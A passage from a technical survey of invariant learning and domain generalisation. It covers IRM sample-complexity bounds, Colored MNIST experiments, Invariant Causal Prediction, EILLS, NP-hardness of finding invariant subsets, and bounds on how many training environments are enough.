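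For these cases Ahuja and colleagues use the linear model from Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem, where η is the label noise and v* is the weight vector of the invariant linear predictor. ERM would converge to v* only if Σ_e π_e 𝔼_e[Xη] = 0, which requires the correlations between the inputs and the noise to cancel exactly across environments. If at least one of these correlations is nonzero, that happens only for a measure-zero set of environment shares π_e. More data therefore doesn't remove the bias, although the bias may be small.

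The guarantee for IRM (Proposition 5) assumes squared loss, a finite H that contains v*, and varied environments. If

N > (16L′⁴/ε²) · log(2|H|/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ every solution of the empirical problem with slack ε/2 satisfies |v − v*|² ≤ ε. With L′ = 1, a million candidates and δ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 takes about 28,000 samples and ε = 0.01 about 2.8 million. Since ε bounds the squared distance, halving the distance takes 16 times as much data.

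L′ = 1 is a favourable choice. For squared loss with labels and predictions between −1 and 1, a single gradient can be as large as 4, which raises the number of samples needed from 28,000 to about 7.2 million.

The proof first uses the diversity of the environments to show that any candidate with a penalty of at most ε is close to v*. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to show that every estimated penalty is within ε/2 of its true value. A candidate that passes the empirical test at ε/2 therefore has a true penalty of at most ε, and v* passes because its true penalty is zero. Because this argument doesn't use training risk, the theorem needs the further assumption that every candidate satisfies |v|² > ω for some ω > 0. Without it, the predictor that always outputs zero would also pass.

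The factor 1/ε² comes from the paired estimator and is not a lower limit for the problem. The learner could instead estimate the gradient in each environment separately, to within √ε/2, and keep the candidates whose root-mean-square gradient is at most √ε/2. With equal numbers of samples in E environments, Hoeffding's inequality gives the same control over the penalty when

N > (8E·L′²/ε) · log(2E|H|/δ).

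For 20 environments and ε = 0.01, this is about 330,000 samples instead of 2.8 million. At ε = 0.1 it makes little difference.

### How strong is the diversity assumption?

Advait Parulekar and Sanjay Shakkottai found an error in an earlier proof of Proposition 5. Ahuja and colleagues corrected it and report that their main findings did not change. The diversity assumption in the corrected version is very strong.

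It concerns the vectors q_e from the infinite-data theorem, which depend on v. For every v with |v − v*|² ≥ ε, the matrix Σ_e q_e q_eᵀ must have no eigenvalue below 1/(4π_min), where π_min is the smallest environment share. This implies the general-position condition at rank 1, so it requires at least 2d environments. Since the gradient in environment e equals 2v·q_e, it also implies G(v) ≥ |v|² > ω for every candidate outside the target radius. Such a candidate fails the constraint as long as ε ≤ ω. (The published proof uses a slightly different eigenvalue bound that includes ω.)

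But the penalty is zero at v* and changes continuously with v, so it can't jump to |v|² at an arbitrarily small distance. For any fixed set of environments, the assumption must fail once ε is small enough. The theorem therefore guarantees a certain accuracy for suitable environments, but it doesn't prove that IRM converges to v* as N grows.

We could avoid this problem with the weaker assumption that G(v) ≥ K·|v − v*|² for every candidate v and some constant K > 0. The second step of the proof still works and gives a squared distance of at most ε/K. The sample sizes above apply when K = 1.

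The other assumptions are easier to relax. A finite list of candidates chosen before seeing the data would contain v* only by luck, so Ahuja and colleagues also consider the class of all linear predictors with |v|² between ω and a maximum Ω. The bound for this class replaces log(2|H|/δ) with a term proportional to d·log(d/ε²), and the constant 16 becomes 32. With ten inputs, ε = 0.1 and every other constant set to 1, the bound is about 210,000 samples.

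The theorem also extends to labels that depend on the core variables through a polynomial of degree p (Proposition 6). The proof replaces the input with all products of up to p of its coordinates and applies the linear result. An input with 10 coordinates becomes one with 110 at degree 2 and 1,110 at degree 3, so the minimum number of environments rises from 20 to 220 and then to 2,220. For d coordinates, the minimum grows like d^p. The observed input must still be a linear mixture of the underlying variables, and the result doesn't cover cross-entropy loss.

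### Colored MNIST and its variants

Colored MNIST is the standard small test of IRM. Arjovsky and colleagues labelled images of handwritten digits by whether the digit was 0–4 or 5–9, then flipped each label with probability 0.25. They then coloured each image red or green to match the resulting label, but mismatched the colour 20% of the time in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment. A model that ignores colour can reach 75% accuracy in every environment.

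ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training but 17.1% in the test environment, while IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%. IRM's predictions were still not fully invariant, especially where the model was most confident. Arjovsky and colleagues suspected that there were too few examples in that range to detect small differences between environments. The comparison favoured IRM because, as Kamath and colleagues point out, the procedure for choosing IRM's settings used accuracy in the test environment.

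Ahuja and colleagues chose the penalty weight using held-out data from the training environments only. They ran the original, anti-causal task and three new variants:

- In the confounded variant, the colour depends on whether the label was flipped and not on the label itself.
- In the hybrid variant, each image follows the anti-causal rule with probability 0.8 and the confounded rule otherwise.
- In the covariate-shift variant, no labels are flipped. The correlation with colour comes from keeping some combinations of digit and colour more often than others.

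The training sets ranged from 1,000 to 60,000 images, with ten trials at each size. The table gives the average error in the test environment, with ERM first and IRM second.

| Training images | Covariate shift | Anti-causal | Confounded | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47% / 43% | 78% / 77% | 65% / 66% | 65% / 67% |
| 5,000 | 24% / 29% | 75% / 75% | 68% / 68% | 63% / 61% |
| 10,000 | 16% / 15% | 75% / 60% | 67% / 59% | 62% / 51% |
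| 30,000 | 10% / 11% | 70% / 50% | 67% / 47% | 60% / 35% |
| 60,000 | 8% / 10% | 72% / 33% | 68% / 45% | 60% / 33% |

Under covariate shift, neither IRM nor ERM is consistently better. In the other three variants, IRM has no clear advantage with 5,000 images or fewer, but it improves a lot with more data, while ERM barely improves.

IRM does worst on the confounded variant. Its error there is 0.45, compared with about 0.7 for ERM. That is only slightly better than guessing, and a model that ignored colour would have an error of 0.25. Colour is useful here mainly in combination with the digit, because the digit shows what the label was before any flip and the colour suggests whether a flip happened. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that overcoming confounding may take more samples, but the last doubling of the data lowered IRM's error by only two percentage points.

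These results are in the direction the theory predicts, but they don't test the theorem for unstable features. The experiments train a neural network classifier on two environments, whereas the theorem covers linear regression with at least 2d environments.

Ahuja and colleagues' regression experiments are closer to the theorem's setting, with ten inputs and squared loss, but they also have two environments instead of the required 20. In the anti-causal case, the squared distance from the invariant predictor was 0.53 for IRM at 1,000 samples and 0.54 at 2,000, compared with 0.75 and 0.77 for ERM. IRM was more accurate but had stopped improving. Two environments may be too few to determine ten coefficients, and choosing the penalty weight on training environments may have favoured weak penalties. In the confounded case, IRM's error was much smaller at 50 samples (0.59 against 1.48), but both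 methods reached 0.07 at 2,000 because ERM's bias happened to be small.

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) likewise finds that IRMv1 doesn't reliably achieve invariance and can overfit when the training environments are limited. It proposes extrapolating the penalty to distributions beyond the observed ones to imitate a more varied set of environments.

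### Models that can fit any labelling

For a neural network, the bound replaces log|H| with a term that grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters. With L′ = 1 and κ = 0.1, the bound requires more than 800 samples per parameter. The networks in the Colored MNIST experiments have roughly 300,000 parameters, so the bound would require more than 240 million images, whereas the largest experiment had 60,000.

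If a class can fit any labelling of the training set, no sample size is large enough. A class that can produce every assignment of two labels to N inputs has at least 2^N members, so log|H| is at least N·log 2. Substituting this into the condition of Proposition 5 gives

N > (16L′⁴/ε²) · (N·log 2 + log(2/δ)).

N now appears on both sides, and the inequality can hold only if ε is greater than about 3.3L′². But the penalty cannot exceed L′², so with ε that large the constraint excludes nothing.

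The estimated penalty also stops being informative. Under squared loss, the gradient on a single example is 2(Φ(x) − y)Φ(x), which is zero whenever the prediction equals the label. A predictor that fits every training label exactly therefore has zero training loss and zero estimated penalty. It solves the empirical problem for every ε ≥ 0, no matter how strongly it relies on spurious features to classify new inputs.

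## What can be guaranteed for linear regression, and at what computational cost?

Linear regression allows much stronger guarantees than neural networks do, provided that each input is a meaningful variable, such as blood pressure or a share price, rather than a pixel. Invariant learning then means choosing which inputs to keep. There are finitely many subsets, and even two environments can be enough to rule out the wrong ones. The difficulty is computational, because d inputs have 2^d subsets.

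The model is Y = v*·X + η, with the same weights v* in every environment. Let S* be the set of inputs with nonzero weight in v*. If the environments differ through interventions on the inputs but not on Y, S* is the set of direct causes of Y. The noise η has mean zero given the inputs in S*, but it may correlate with other inputs, which makes those inputs spurious.

### Invariant Causal Prediction

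Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proposed a method called Invariant Causal Prediction (ICP). They also assume that η is independent of the inputs in S* and has the same distribution in every environment. ICP has two steps:

1. For every subset S, test at significance level α whether the regression of Y on the inputs in S has the same coefficients and the same error distribution in all environments.
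2. Return the inputs that belong to every subset that passed.

With probability at least 1 − α, the set ICP returns contains only members of S*. This is because a valid test rejects S* with probability at most α, and if S* passes, the intersection can't contain anything outside S*. ICP needs no correction for running 2^d tests, because the guarantee depends only on the test of S*. It also gives a confidence region for v*, the union of the ordinary confidence regions from all the subsets that passed, which contains v* with probability at least 1 − 2α.

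For Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues use a test that is valid at any sample size large enough to fit the regressions. The test fits a regression to all environments but one, predicts the labels in the remaining one, and checks whether the errors are larger than chance would explain. A faster approximate version fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of its errors between environments.

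The guarantee limits only false inclusions, so a method that always returned the empty set would also satisfy it. ICP often returns the empty set, and a small example shows why.

### One cause and one effect in two environments

Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, use a model with three variables. X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect of it:

- X₁ is normal with mean 0 and variance ½;
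- Y = X₁ + η, where η has variance ½;
- X₂ = s·Y + independent noise of variance 1.

Let s be 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second. Then Var(Y) = 1, Var(X₂) = s² + 1, Cov(X₂, Y) = s and Cov(X₁, X₂) = s/2. Regressing Y on X₂ alone gives the coefficient s/(s² + 1). Regressing Y on both inputs gives the coefficients 2/(s² + 2) for X₁ and s/(s² + 2) for X₂.

| Inputs used | Coefficients, s = 1 | Coefficients, s = 2 | Error variance, s = 1 | Error variance, s = 2 |
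|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X₂ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

With enough data, ICP rejects both subsets that contain X₂. In the regression on both inputs, the weight on X₂ happens to be the same in the two environments, but the weight on X₁ halves. ICP accepts {X₁}, and it also accepts the empty set because Y has the same distribution in both environments. The intersection of the accepted subsets is therefore empty, and more samples wouldn't change this.

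ICP would return the cause if the variance of X₁ in the second environment were 2 instead of ½. The variance of Y there would rise to 2.5, and the test would reject the empty set. The coefficient in the regression on X₂ alone would become 0.45, which still differs from 0.5, and the regression on both inputs would be the same as before. Only {X₁} would pass.

Peters and colleagues prove that in linear Gaussian models, given unlimited data, ICP finds every direct cause if, for each input, some experiment shifts that input separately. Two environments are also enough if the second randomly changes the noise on all the inputs at once. Peters and colleagues do not say how many samples are enough for ICP to find the causes.

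### Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares

Fan and colleagues replace the tests with a single objective, which they call Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares (EILLS):

minimise over v: R(v) + λ · Σ_{j: v_j ≠ 0} (1/E) Σ_e ( 𝔼_e[X_j(Y − v·X)] )².

R is the mean squared error averaged over environments. Apart from a factor of −2, the expectation in the penalty is the derivative of the risk in environment e with respect to the weight v_j. The penalty is therefore zero exactly when no change to the nonzero weights would lower the risk in any environment. This is stricter than IRMv1's test, which only checks whether rescaling the whole prediction would lower the risk. Inputs with zero weight don't contribute to the penalty, so a model can ignore X₂ without being penalised for it.

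In the example, using X₁ alone gives a risk of 0.5 and a penalty of zero. The pooled regression has weights 0.53 and 0.32, a risk of 0.26 and a penalty of 0.017 before multiplying by λ. Some predictor that uses X₂ has the lowest objective until λ reaches about 17, above which the minimiser uses X₁ alone. EILLS therefore succeeds on data for which ICP returns the empty set, because the risk term rules that set out.

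Identification requires every subset of inputs to have different best coefficients in at least two environments if it contains an input whose covariance with η, averaged over environments, isn't zero. Two environments can satisfy this for any d, whereas the IRM sample bounds for linear regression needed at least 2d environments. IRM's linear representations can combine inputs in any direction, some of which may look stable by coincidence, while EILLS can only keep or drop whole inputs.

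The condition can still fail, for example when s is ½ in one environment and 2 in the other. Regressing on X₂ alone then gives a coefficient of 0.4 in both environments and an average squared error of 0.5, the same error as X₁ gives, so the EILLS objective can't distinguish the cause from the effect. ICP would reject X₂ here because it compares error variances across environments, and these are 0.8 and 0.2.

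Fan and colleagues prove that, when the condition holds, v* is the unique minimiser for any λ above a threshold. The threshold is proportional to the largest ratio, over the problematic subsets, of the squared average bias to the variance of the coefficients between environments. λ must therefore be large when the environments barely differ. The formula is very conservative, giving about 9,400 for the example with s = 1 and s = 2, where 17 is enough. This matters because too large a λ does harm in finite samples. In a simulation with 300 samples per environment, EILLS kept all three true features for λ between 15 and 3,000, but above 4,000 the penalty favoured a predictor that used only one of them.

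### The error rate and what it implies for new environments

With n samples in each of E environments, the distance between the EILLS estimate and v* is, with high probability, at most a constant times

√(d/(nE)) + d/n.

This bound holds for sub-Gaussian data when λ is of constant order and above its threshold, the inputs are not close to collinear, and no true coefficient is much smaller than 1/√d. The first term is the usual rate for regressing on d inputs with all nE samples. The second comes from squaring estimated gradients and is smaller than the first when E is below n/d. With d = 10, n = 1,000 and E = 2, the terms are 0.071 and 0.010 before constants. When the first term dominates, halving the error takes four times as much data, compared with 16 times as much under the IRM bound.

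If S* were known, regressing on those inputs alone would give a rate of √(|S*|/(nE)). EILLS comes close to this rate with enough data to drop the spurious inputs, because the number of non-spurious inputs then replaces d in the bound. If 9 of 12 inputs are not spurious and 3 of those are true features, the first term of the bound is √3 times this rate.

The selection theorem guarantees that, for large enough n, EILLS keeps every input in S* and drops every input whose average covariance with η is nonzero. It may also keep harmless inputs unrelated to η. ICP, by contrast, may miss inputs in S* but rarely includes inputs outside it. The n that EILLS requires grows as the true coefficients get smaller and as the spurious inputs get more stable. EILLS may need n of order (d/c)(1/(cE) + 1) to remove a spurious input whose covariance with η is at most c. The bound on the distance to v* still holds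 with fewer samples than selection needs.

Fan and colleagues also connect this distance to OOD risk. Let F contain every distribution with the same conditional mean of Y given the inputs in S*, with conditional variance at most σ² and with 𝔼[X_j²] ≤ σ² for each input. The worst-case risk of v* over F is σ², and no linear predictor does better. For any other v, the excess is at least σ²|v − v*|² and at most

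σ²d²|v − v*|² + 2σ²d|v_out|,

where v_out is the part of v outside S*. Errors in the weights of true features enter only through the squared term. Weight left on other inputs also enters linearly, since a new environment can make those inputs correlate with η in whichever direction does most damage. Dropping spurious inputs completely is therefore worth more than the estimation error alone suggests.

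### More inputs than samples, and nonlinear predictors

When d exceeds n, Fan and colleagues add a fixed penalty for every input with nonzero weight. This also removes the harmless inputs that the invariance penalty leaves in, so the estimator selects exactly S* with probability at least 1 − d⁻¹⁰. For a fixed number of environments, n must be large compared with |S*| · log d / b², where b is the smallest absolute value among the true coefficients. When no input is spurious, ordinary regression with the same fixed penalty needs n to be large compared with (|S*| + 1/b²) · log d. With |S*| = 10 and b = 0.5, these expressions are 40 log d and 14 log d. Adding environments widens the range of fixed penalties that work, but each environment still needs enough samples.

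In simulations with 12 inputs, the squared error of pooled least squares stayed near 4 regardless of sample size, while the error of EILLS was about 0.1 with 200 samples per environment. ICP failed to select the true features even with 1,000 samples. IRM stayed close to pooled least squares, even though Fan and colleagues chose its penalty weight by comparing its predictions with those of the true coefficients.

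*Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (Yihong Gu, Cong Fang, Peter Bühlmann and Jianqing Fan, 2024) extends the approach to nonlinear predictors. The linear penalty checks only whether prediction errors correlate with each selected input, but an invariant conditional mean requires that the errors not correlate with any function of those inputs. The neural version trains a second network to find a function that correlates with the errors, while training the predictor to remove any such correlation. If the predictor and the second network are both linear, the bias that the theory has to control reduces to one determined by the average covariance between the inputs and η, as in EILLS.

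The error guarantees for both methods apply to the global minimiser of the objective. Gradient descent works well in practice when the choice of inputs is turned into a smooth problem, including in simulations with 70 inputs, but Gu and colleagues note that it is not guaranteed to find the global minimum. The exact alternative is to search all subsets of the inputs. *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that ICP and EILLS took more than half an hour with 25 inputs, which have about 34 million subsets.

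### Why no fast algorithm works in every case

Gu and colleagues prove their NP-hardness result by turning a standard hard problem, 3SAT, into a regression problem with two environments. A 3SAT instance is a list of m clauses, such as "a is true or b is false or c is true", and the task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause holds.

Seven of the eight ways to set a clause's three true-or-false variables satisfy the clause. The construction has one input for each satisfying setting of each of the m clauses, plus one extra input, so d = 7m + 1. In the first environment, the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, and each has covariance 1 with Y, so the best coefficients on any subset are all 1. A subset is therefore invariant only if its best coefficients are also all 1 in the second environment. This requires each selected input's covariance with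 Y to equal the sum of its own variance and its covariances with the other selected inputs.

In the second environment, two options have covariance 1 if they contradict each other or belong to the same clause, and 0 otherwise. Each option has covariance ½ with the extra input. Ignoring a minor adjustment for clauses that repeat a variable, every variance is 5d. An option has covariance 5d + ½ with Y, and the extra input has covariance 5d + m/2 with Y. The sums then work out as follows:

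- For a selected option, the sum is 5d, plus the number of selected options that clash with it, plus ½ if the subset includes the extra input. It equals 5d + ½ only if the extra input is in and nothing clashes.
- For the extra input, the sum is 5d plus half the number of selected options. It equals 5d + m/2 only if there are exactly m options.

An invariant subset therefore contains one option per clause with no contradictions, and these options give a satisfying assignment. Any fast method for finding invariant subsets would also solve 3SAT quickly.

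The problem remains hard even when there is only one non-empty invariant subset. Each satisfying assignment of the 3SAT formula corresponds to exactly one such subset, so a formula with a single solution gives a regression problem with a single non-empty invariant subset, and EILLS's identification condition holds. Valiant and Vazirani showed that 3SAT stays hard when the formula has at most one solution. Their reduction is randomised, so a fast algorithm for this case would give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP.

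Approximate answers are hard to compute as well. In the construction, the invariant coefficients are all 0 or 1, so rounding a good enough approximation recovers the subset. Unless P = NP, then, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a squared error below 1/(20d), relative to the variance of Y. This threshold is small when d is large, so Gu and colleagues strengthen the result by putting the hard problem into a block of about d^(ε/3) inputs and filling the rest with inputs that contain no invariant subset. The accuracy needed for rounding then depends on the size of the block, and the total number of inputs remains polynomial in the length of the formula. So for every fixed ε > 0, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a squared error below the order of d^(−ε) on all problems. With ε = 0.01 and a million inputs, d^(−ε) is 0.87.

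More data doesn't help, because the theorem assumes the learner already knows the exact covariances. The problem remains hard when the covariance matrices are sparse, and also under ICP's stricter definition of invariance. Sparse regression is easier in that polynomial-time methods such as the lasso (least squares with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients) still predict reasonably well. But the theorem concerns the worst case, so many real problems may be much easier.

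### Fast methods under extra assumptions

Gu and colleagues also propose an estimator that searches only small subsets. For each input j, it measures how much the best linear prediction from each subset of at most k inputs that includes j varies between environments. The smallest variation becomes a weight w(j). The estimator then runs a lasso on the pooled data with penalty λ · Σ_j w(j)|v_j|, which is a convex problem. With 100 inputs and k = 2, there are 5,050 subsets to check, compared with about 10³⁰ in a full search.

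For a large enough λ, the population version returns v* if EILLS's identification condition holds and every true feature belongs to some invariant subset of at most k inputs. With k = 1, the second condition holds if the true features are uncorrelated with each other in every environment. In the example with s = 1 and s = 2, w is 0 for X₁ and 0.085 for X₂, and the estimator returns the causal regression once λ exceeds about 4.7 (with inputs scaled to unit variance). In the 3SAT construction, every non-empty invariant subset has m + 1 inputs, so a search limited to small subsets finds none, and the estimator may then penalise true features along with spurious ones.

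Its error bound, of order √(d(log n + k log d)/n), is also weaker than that of EILLS and doesn't improve with more environments. However, a smaller λ gives a compromise between v* and the pooled regression. This compromise can predict better than either when the spurious correlations in a new environment weaken but don't reverse.

Gu and colleagues tested the estimator on share prices, using two periods of 100 days as training environments and k = 2. In the worst of four later periods, it explained 13% of the variance in American Tower's daily returns and 5% for Simon Property Group. Most competing methods did worse than predicting zero. The estimator also had the lowest average error on four climate variables, but for air temperature its lead over the next best method (3.78 against 3.90) was small compared with the variation between runs.

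Wang and colleagues avoid the subset search by assuming more about how environments differ. In their setting, the linear relations among the variables stay fixed, and each environment only adds its own random disturbance to the inputs. They minimise the worst weighted combination of the environments' risks and allow some weights to be negative, which pushes the risks towards equality. The objective isn't convex, but under their identification condition every stationary point is a global minimum. A standard gradient method therefore converges to the causal coefficients in polynomial time, and two environments can be enough for any number of inputs. The three-variable example falls outside this setting because its environments differ in the coefficient s.

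### Minimal invariant sets in kernel spaces

*What Environment Invariance Identifies* drops the linear model and compares, across environments, the whole distribution of Y given the selected inputs. It represents each conditional distribution as an operator between function spaces defined by kernels, which measure similarity between data points. A subset S of the inputs is invariant if its operators are the same in all environments. D(S), the sum of the operators' squared distances from their average, measures how far S is from invariance.

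The invariant subsets are exactly those that contain every direct cause of Y and none of its direct or indirect effects. The set of direct causes is therefore the unique smallest invariant subset, though there are usually others. This holds only if every subset that contains an effect or omits a direct cause is unstable across the environments. In the three-variable example, the empty set omits a direct cause but is still invariant, because nothing changes the distribution of X₁.

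Recovering the causes from finite data also requires a margin Δ > 0, so that D(S) ≥ Δ for every non-invariant subset that the method considers. Without it, no sample size would be enough to tell weak instability from noise. The method first screens the d inputs and then tests subsets from the resulting pool. The number of samples in the smallest environment must be at least of order

max{ s_c · log d, (C · E(1 + √E)² · log(KE/δ) / Δ)^(1/(2b)) },

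where s_c is the number of causes, K is the number of candidate subsets, C is a constant and b ≤ ½ is the rate at which the operators can be estimated. The first term is the cost of screening, and it grows only logarithmically with d. The second is the cost of estimating the operators accurately enough to resolve the margin. If b = ½, halving Δ doubles this term, and if b = ¼ it quadruples it. The theorem takes the estimation rate as an assumption and requires the screening step to keep every true cause. The search also remains exponential in s_c.

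A reliable test is hard to build in this setting because strong interventions leave little overlap between the inputs seen in different environments. Two natural test designs rejected the true causes in 49% and 100% of trials on linear data, although the nominal rate was 5%. The paper's chosen design rejected them in 6% to 9% of trials, depending on the mechanism. With 1,000 inputs, four causes and five environments, choosing the smallest accepted subset recovered the causes exactly in none of eight trials at n = 250 and in three of eight at n = 2,000. Intersecting all the accepted subsets, as ICP does, gave no false positives at n = 2,000 but missed more than half of the causes. Linear ICP also gave no false positives at that sample size and found half of the causes.

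## Does invariance on the training environments carry over to new ones?

The guarantees for linear regression assume that the training environments expose every unstable predictor. If they don't, a predictor can look invariant in training and then change in a new environment. OOD risk is a maximum over the family F, so a single such environment can make it large, however rare.

A weaker promise treats environments as random. Suppose the training environments and all future ones are independent draws from the same distribution 𝒟 over environments. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training data, the learned predictor f should then satisfy

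P(R_e(f) > τ) ≤ δ′ for a new environment e drawn from 𝒟.

With δ′ = 0.05, the risk may exceed τ in one new hospital out of 20.

This guarantee doesn't require invariance. In the earlier Gaussian example, μ_c + μ_s has a much higher robust error than the invariant classifier μ_c. But if 𝒟 only produces values of θ between 0.5 and 1, the error of μ_c + μ_s is at most 9%, compared with 16% for μ_c. The spurious feature is then worth using, as long as future environments come from 𝒟.

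### Random interventions on a causal model

Parulekar, Shanmugam and Shakkottai (2023) ask in *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations* whether invariance itself carries over under this kind of sampling. In their linear causal model, each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise. Each environment is a random intervention that either fixes a variable at some value (a hard intervention) or changes the weights on its causes (a soft one). No intervention changes the equation for the label.

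With finite data, exact invariance is too much to ask, so they allow a tolerance. For methods that select and weight inputs, a predictor v·X is ε-approximately invariant if, in every training environment, the vector with components

2v_j · 𝔼_e[X_j(v·X − Y)]

has length at most ε. Apart from sign and a factor of 2, each component is the expectation in the EILLS penalty multiplied by the weight v_j. An input with a very small weight therefore barely counts, and the zero predictor always passes. Parulekar and colleagues also drop IRM's risk term. Their theorem covers every predictor that passes the test, but it doesn't say that any of them is accurate.

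One of their examples shows how a predictor can pass by coincidence. Let X₁ and all the noise terms be standard normal, and let

- X₂ = X₁ + noise;
- X₃ = aX₁ + bX₂ + noise;
- Y = X₂ + X₃ + noise.

Only a and b change between environments. Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a slope of 1 + a + b. Regressing on X₂ alone gives 1 + b + a/2, because the average of X₁ given X₂ is X₂/2. If a = −b in every training environment, the two routes from X₁ to X₃ cancel, so the slope on X₁ is 1 in all of them.

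| a, b | Slope on X₁ alone | Slope on X₂ alone | Slopes on X₂ and X₃ together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1, 1 |
| 2, −2 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 |
| −1, 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 (new) | 3 | 2.5 | 1, 1 |

Parulekar and colleagues name X₂ as the misleadingly stable input in both their 2022 preprint and the published version, but by their equations it should be X₁. The example's point still holds, because no number of environments with a = −b would reveal that the slope on X₁ can change.

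Causal discovery methods usually assume faithfulness, which rules out such cancellations. Exact cancellation is a coincidence, but near-cancellation is common in linear models and hard to distinguish from exact cancellation. If a + b were 0.01 in one environment, the slope on X₁ would be 1.01 instead of 1. With b near −1 and 10,000 samples, the standard error of that slope is 0.014, which is larger than the 0.01 difference.

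A second example shows that a worst-case guarantee can require exponentially many training environments. X₁ always equals 1. In each environment, each of X₂, …, X_d is set to 0 with probability ½ and otherwise copies the variable before it. The label copies X_d, so it is 0 unless every variable in the chain copies. Always predicting 0 therefore fails in only one environment out of 2^(d−1), or about one in a million for d = 21. A learner would need on the order of 2^d random environments to see that case, but the probabilistic guarantee doesn't have to cover it.

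### How many random environments are enough?

Parulekar and colleagues prove that approximate invariance carries over if the number of training environments is at least of order

(d⁴ + log(1/δ)) / δ′.

The proof treats invariance as a classification problem in which the environments are the examples. Each predictor v divides environments into those where it passes the test and those where it fails. We want a predictor that passes in all the training environments to pass in nearly all new ones.

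Standard learning theory gives the number of examples this takes in terms of the VC dimension of the class of classifiers, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The squared length of the vector above is a polynomial of degree 4 in the weights v_j, with coefficients that depend on the environment. There are at most (d + 1)⁴ products of up to four weights. If we treat each product as a separate coordinate, the test becomes a linear inequality. Linear classifiers in that many dimensions have a VC dimension of about d⁴.

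With d = 10 and δ′ = 0.1, the formula gives 100,000 environments, ignoring constants. If the representation can be any linear map instead of a selection of inputs, d⁴ becomes d⁸. That version also allows hidden variables, provided some linear map of the observations recovers the label's direct causes. Both counts are far larger than the worst-case counts for linear IRM, which grow only linearly with dimension but assume the environments are in general position.

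The theorem is stated as a guarantee that, in all but a share δ′ of new environments, every predictor that passed in training passes again. The proof shows only that each of these predictors fails in at most a share δ′ of new environments. Different predictors can fail in different environments, so some might fail in any given new environment. The difference matters little to someone who deploys a single predictor.

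The number of environments does not depend on d when the interventions are local. For hard interventions on a fixed set of k variables, d⁴ becomes k⁴, because the test then depends on the environment only through the k assigned values. For k = 3 and δ′ = 0.1, this gives 810 environments before constant factors. For soft interventions on k variables with at most g direct causes each, d⁴ becomes g^(4k), which is 4,096 when k = 3 and g = 2.

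The number of samples per environment still depends on d. It has to be at least

(4dL²/ε²) · (log(2dE/δ) + d² · log(1 + 8d^(3/2)/ε)),

where L bounds the inputs. This grows like d³/ε², apart from logarithms. A predictor that passes at tolerance ε on the sample then passes at 2ε in most new environments. With d = 10, L = 1, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and 100,000 environments, the requirement is about 3.2 million samples in each.

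Parulekar and colleagues found that far fewer environments were enough in a simulation with seven variables, three of which could be intervened on. They drew between 3 and 20 training interventions, with 200,000 samples each, and looked for subsets of inputs whose regression coefficients barely varied across them. Most of these subsets stayed stable in a large share of 100 new environments. The share was lower in a case the theorem doesn't cover, where the new environments came from a different distribution that randomly flipped the signs of the causal weights.

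### The domain shattering dimension

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, drop the causal model and require only low error. They assume that the class H contains some predictor with reasonably low error in every environment. The learner estimates each predictor's error in each training environment and picks the predictor whose highest estimated error is lowest, without looking for invariance.

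Pooled ERM can fail here even with perfect estimates. Suppose H contains two predictors. The first has an error of 0.3 in every environment, and the second has an error of 0 in half the environments and 0.5 in the other half. ERM picks the second because it has the lower average error, 0.25.

The number of environments needed depends on how freely predictors in H can do well in some environments and badly in others. Dwork and colleagues say that H shatters a set of environments, at threshold τ with margin α, if for every subset H contains a predictor with error below τ − α in that subset and above τ in the rest. The domain shattering dimension G is the size of the largest set that H shatters.

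In the Gaussian model, a linear classifier's error is monotone in θ, so it can't be low at two values of θ and high at one in between. Therefore no three environments can be shattered. The pair θ = 1 and θ = −1 can be shattered, for instance with τ = 0.3 and α = 0.1. In that case μ_c has low error in both environments, −μ_c has low error in neither, and μ_c + μ_s and μ_c − μ_s each have low error in a different one. So G = 2, whatever the input dimension.

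Suppose some predictor in H has error at most τ − α − 2ε in every environment, and the learner's estimates are all within ε of the truth. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new environments in which the chosen predictor's error exceeds τ is at most of order

(G · log²E + log(1/δ)) / E.

Dwork and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a share below the order of (G + log(1/δ))/E. The two bounds therefore match up to the log²E factor, although the lower bound uses a slightly stricter error threshold and may require adding a few environments to the family. Some addition like this is necessary because, if the environments had no inputs in common, a learner who knew the family could choose a good predictor without any data.

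G is at most of order V · log(1/α), where V is the ordinary VC dimension of H, and for some classes it is that large. Any class that is learnable from a single distribution is therefore learnable across environments in this sense. G can be much smaller than V. Suppose there are K reference environments, and every environment can be matched to one of them so that every predictor's error differs by at most α/2 between the two. Then G is at most K.

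In the Gaussian model, V = d while G = 2, so a higher dimension raises the number of samples needed from each environment but not the number of environments. Estimating every classifier's error to within ε takes on the order of (V + log(E/δ))/ε² examples per environment. Like VC dimension, G is usually hard to compute, so a practitioner can rarely check whether the available environments are enough.

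### Average risk over new environments

Many general-purpose methods aim for a low average risk over 𝒟. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, bound this average with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of predictors can fit random signs on a given number of points. Write ℛ_m for its value on m points. For losses between 0 and 1 that change no faster than the prediction does, with probability at least 1 − 2δ every predictor's average risk over 𝒟 is at most its average training loss plus

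2ℛ_{nE} + 2ℛ_E + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2nE)) + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2E)).

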